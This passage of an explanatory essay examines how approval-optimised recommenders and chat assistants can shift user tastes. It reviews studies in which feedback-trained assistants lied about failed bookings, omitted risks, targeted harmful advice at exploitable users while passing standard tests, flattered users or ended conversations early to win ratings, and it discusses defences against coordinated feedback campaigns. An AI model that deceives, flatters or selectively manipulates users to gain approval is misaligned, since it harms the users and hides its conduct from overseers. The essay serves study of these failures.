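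Asking for consent depends on the platform being able to predict the effect, a problem the 2022 method has only begun to address. People can also misjudge a change they haven't experienced. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could influence the meta-preferences themselves. Suppose it first spends one round on posts that praise people who question official reports, at an approval of 0.4, and Maria then consents to the rest. The total is 6 × 0.4 + 14 × 0.9 = 15, still well above 12. A platform can reduce this risk by asking for consent before it shows anything on the subject, and by never rewarding the system for obtaining it.

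### Assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants provide the closest tests of training a system on its users' direct feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did, which improved their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks. This resembles policy B because the system gained approval by first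 changing what the person did, although the researchers acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

They also tested a mix of users in which only some were easy to exploit. These users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

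The researchers tried two defences. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Having a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, though, the filter blocked lying, the most obvious way to avoid a bad rating, and the assistant learned to talk people out of their trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather.

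Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so live tests are important. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on the hearts that people gave its replies. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. They built a model to predict hearts, then gave its predictions either a small or a larger weight alongside their usual measures of helpfulness and safety.

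| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in several replies in a row. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts, and the model correctly predicted an increase for this version. But once the developers trained the assistant to earn hearts, a heart was weaker evidence that a reply had been useful.

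OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

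OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. It began withdrawing the model three days after completing the release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results are good.

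### What this means for recommenders

Both kinds of system have the same incentive, but a recommender has fewer ways to act on it. It mostly selects posts that other people wrote, so it can't make up a lie about Maria's booking. It can still select a confident false post over a careful one, and if confident falsehoods win approval, people will write more of them.

A recommender could find targeting easier than the assistant did. The assistant had to recognise exploitable users from a few lines of text, while a recommender has years of each person's history and is designed to produce a different list for everyone. Average approval would hide the harm. If approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9 among 2% of users and stays the same among the rest, the overall figure rises by 0.008, which a company would probably count as a small success.

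Human testers would also find the problem harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o could see the flattery, but a tester who opens a personalised feed sees only their own. The platform would need to get permission from the users whose approval had risen most, then check what had replaced the earlier posts in their feeds.

The assistant studies provide little evidence about slow changes in taste. Conversations in Williams and colleagues' main experiments lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour was not much worse. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but they didn't demonstrate this in their experiments. None of the three cases included a measure of whether users' tastes had changed.

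In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is a sensible response to flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not solve Maria's case, where policy B wins because it does better in the long term.

A separate measure of quality could help more, because the raters who provide it haven't spent 20 rounds reading the posts that changed Maria's mind. Suppose raters who check accuracy give A's posts 0.8 and B's 0.3, and the platform adds this score with weight λ. The totals are then 12 + 16λ for A and 15.5 + 6λ for B, so A wins once λ passes 0.35. This method puts the raters' judgement above Maria's later opinion, and the platform should say so openly. The method also fails if the company tunes λ to maximise approval, because approval is highest when λ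 is zero.

### Strategic users and organised groups

Users can shape the system's data too. Maria may scroll quickly past a crash report that she would like to read, because she has learned that pausing on one brings ten more. She may press "Not interested" on a post she likes when she has seen enough of the topic. This is a reasonable way to manage her own feed, but it becomes a problem when the platform uses her press to predict what other people want, because the model treats the press as evidence that she disliked the post.

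Organised groups use feedback to try to change what other people see in their feeds. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users see a post and 40 of them press "Not interested". If 400 opponents agree to press the button too, the post gets 440 rejections, 11 times as many as it would have had without them.

Capping the number of rejections counted per post limits the damage. With a cap of 100, the attack multiplies the count by 2.5 instead of 11, but a post that 1,000 people independently reject also counts as having 100. Trust scores are more selective because they weight each user's rejections by that user's record. If the opponents' accounts have a record of unfounded complaints and each counts for a tenth of a normal user, the total is 80. However, patient attackers can earn trust first by reporting posts that actually break the rules, and new users with valid complaints may count for too little.

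Random sampling prevents the attackers from choosing when to give feedback. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people can game both controls and engagement, whereas a survey goes to a random sample. If the platform asks a random 1% of the post's viewers whether they were satisfied, it reaches about 1,000 ordinary users and four opponents. If 20% of the ordinary users are dissatisfied and everyone answers, the opponents raise the dissatisfied share only from 20% to 20.3%.

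Low response rates weaken this protection considerably. If 2% of ordinary users answer, they give 20 answers, four of them negative. If all four opponents also answer, eight of the 24 answers are negative, or 33%. Weighting for nonresponse brings the figure back to 20.3%, but only if the platform can tell that the opponents were almost certain to answer. If they ignore most other surveys, their response histories look like those of ordinary users.

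A platform can also measure the diversity of the people who engage with an item, and Cunningham and colleagues report that several do. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged only one side. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which user-written notes to show on disputed tweets. A campaign by 400 people from one political camp would count for less under such a rule, though its organisers could run fake accounts that pose as the other side.

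None of these defences would stop policy B. Maria is one honest user with a good record, so caps and trust scores don't affect her, and a random survey would accurately record her new approval of 0.9.

Random assignment could at least show that her tastes have changed. The platform would give one group policy A and another policy B, then show each group a few of the posts the other group sees. In this example, people under A would rate the cover-up stories 0.4 and people under B would rate them 0.9. The platform would also have to follow up with people who quit, because otherwise the gap could mean that everyone who hated the stories had left. If the gap remained, the platform could describe the change to people under A, whose tastes B hasn't affected, and ask whether they would want it.
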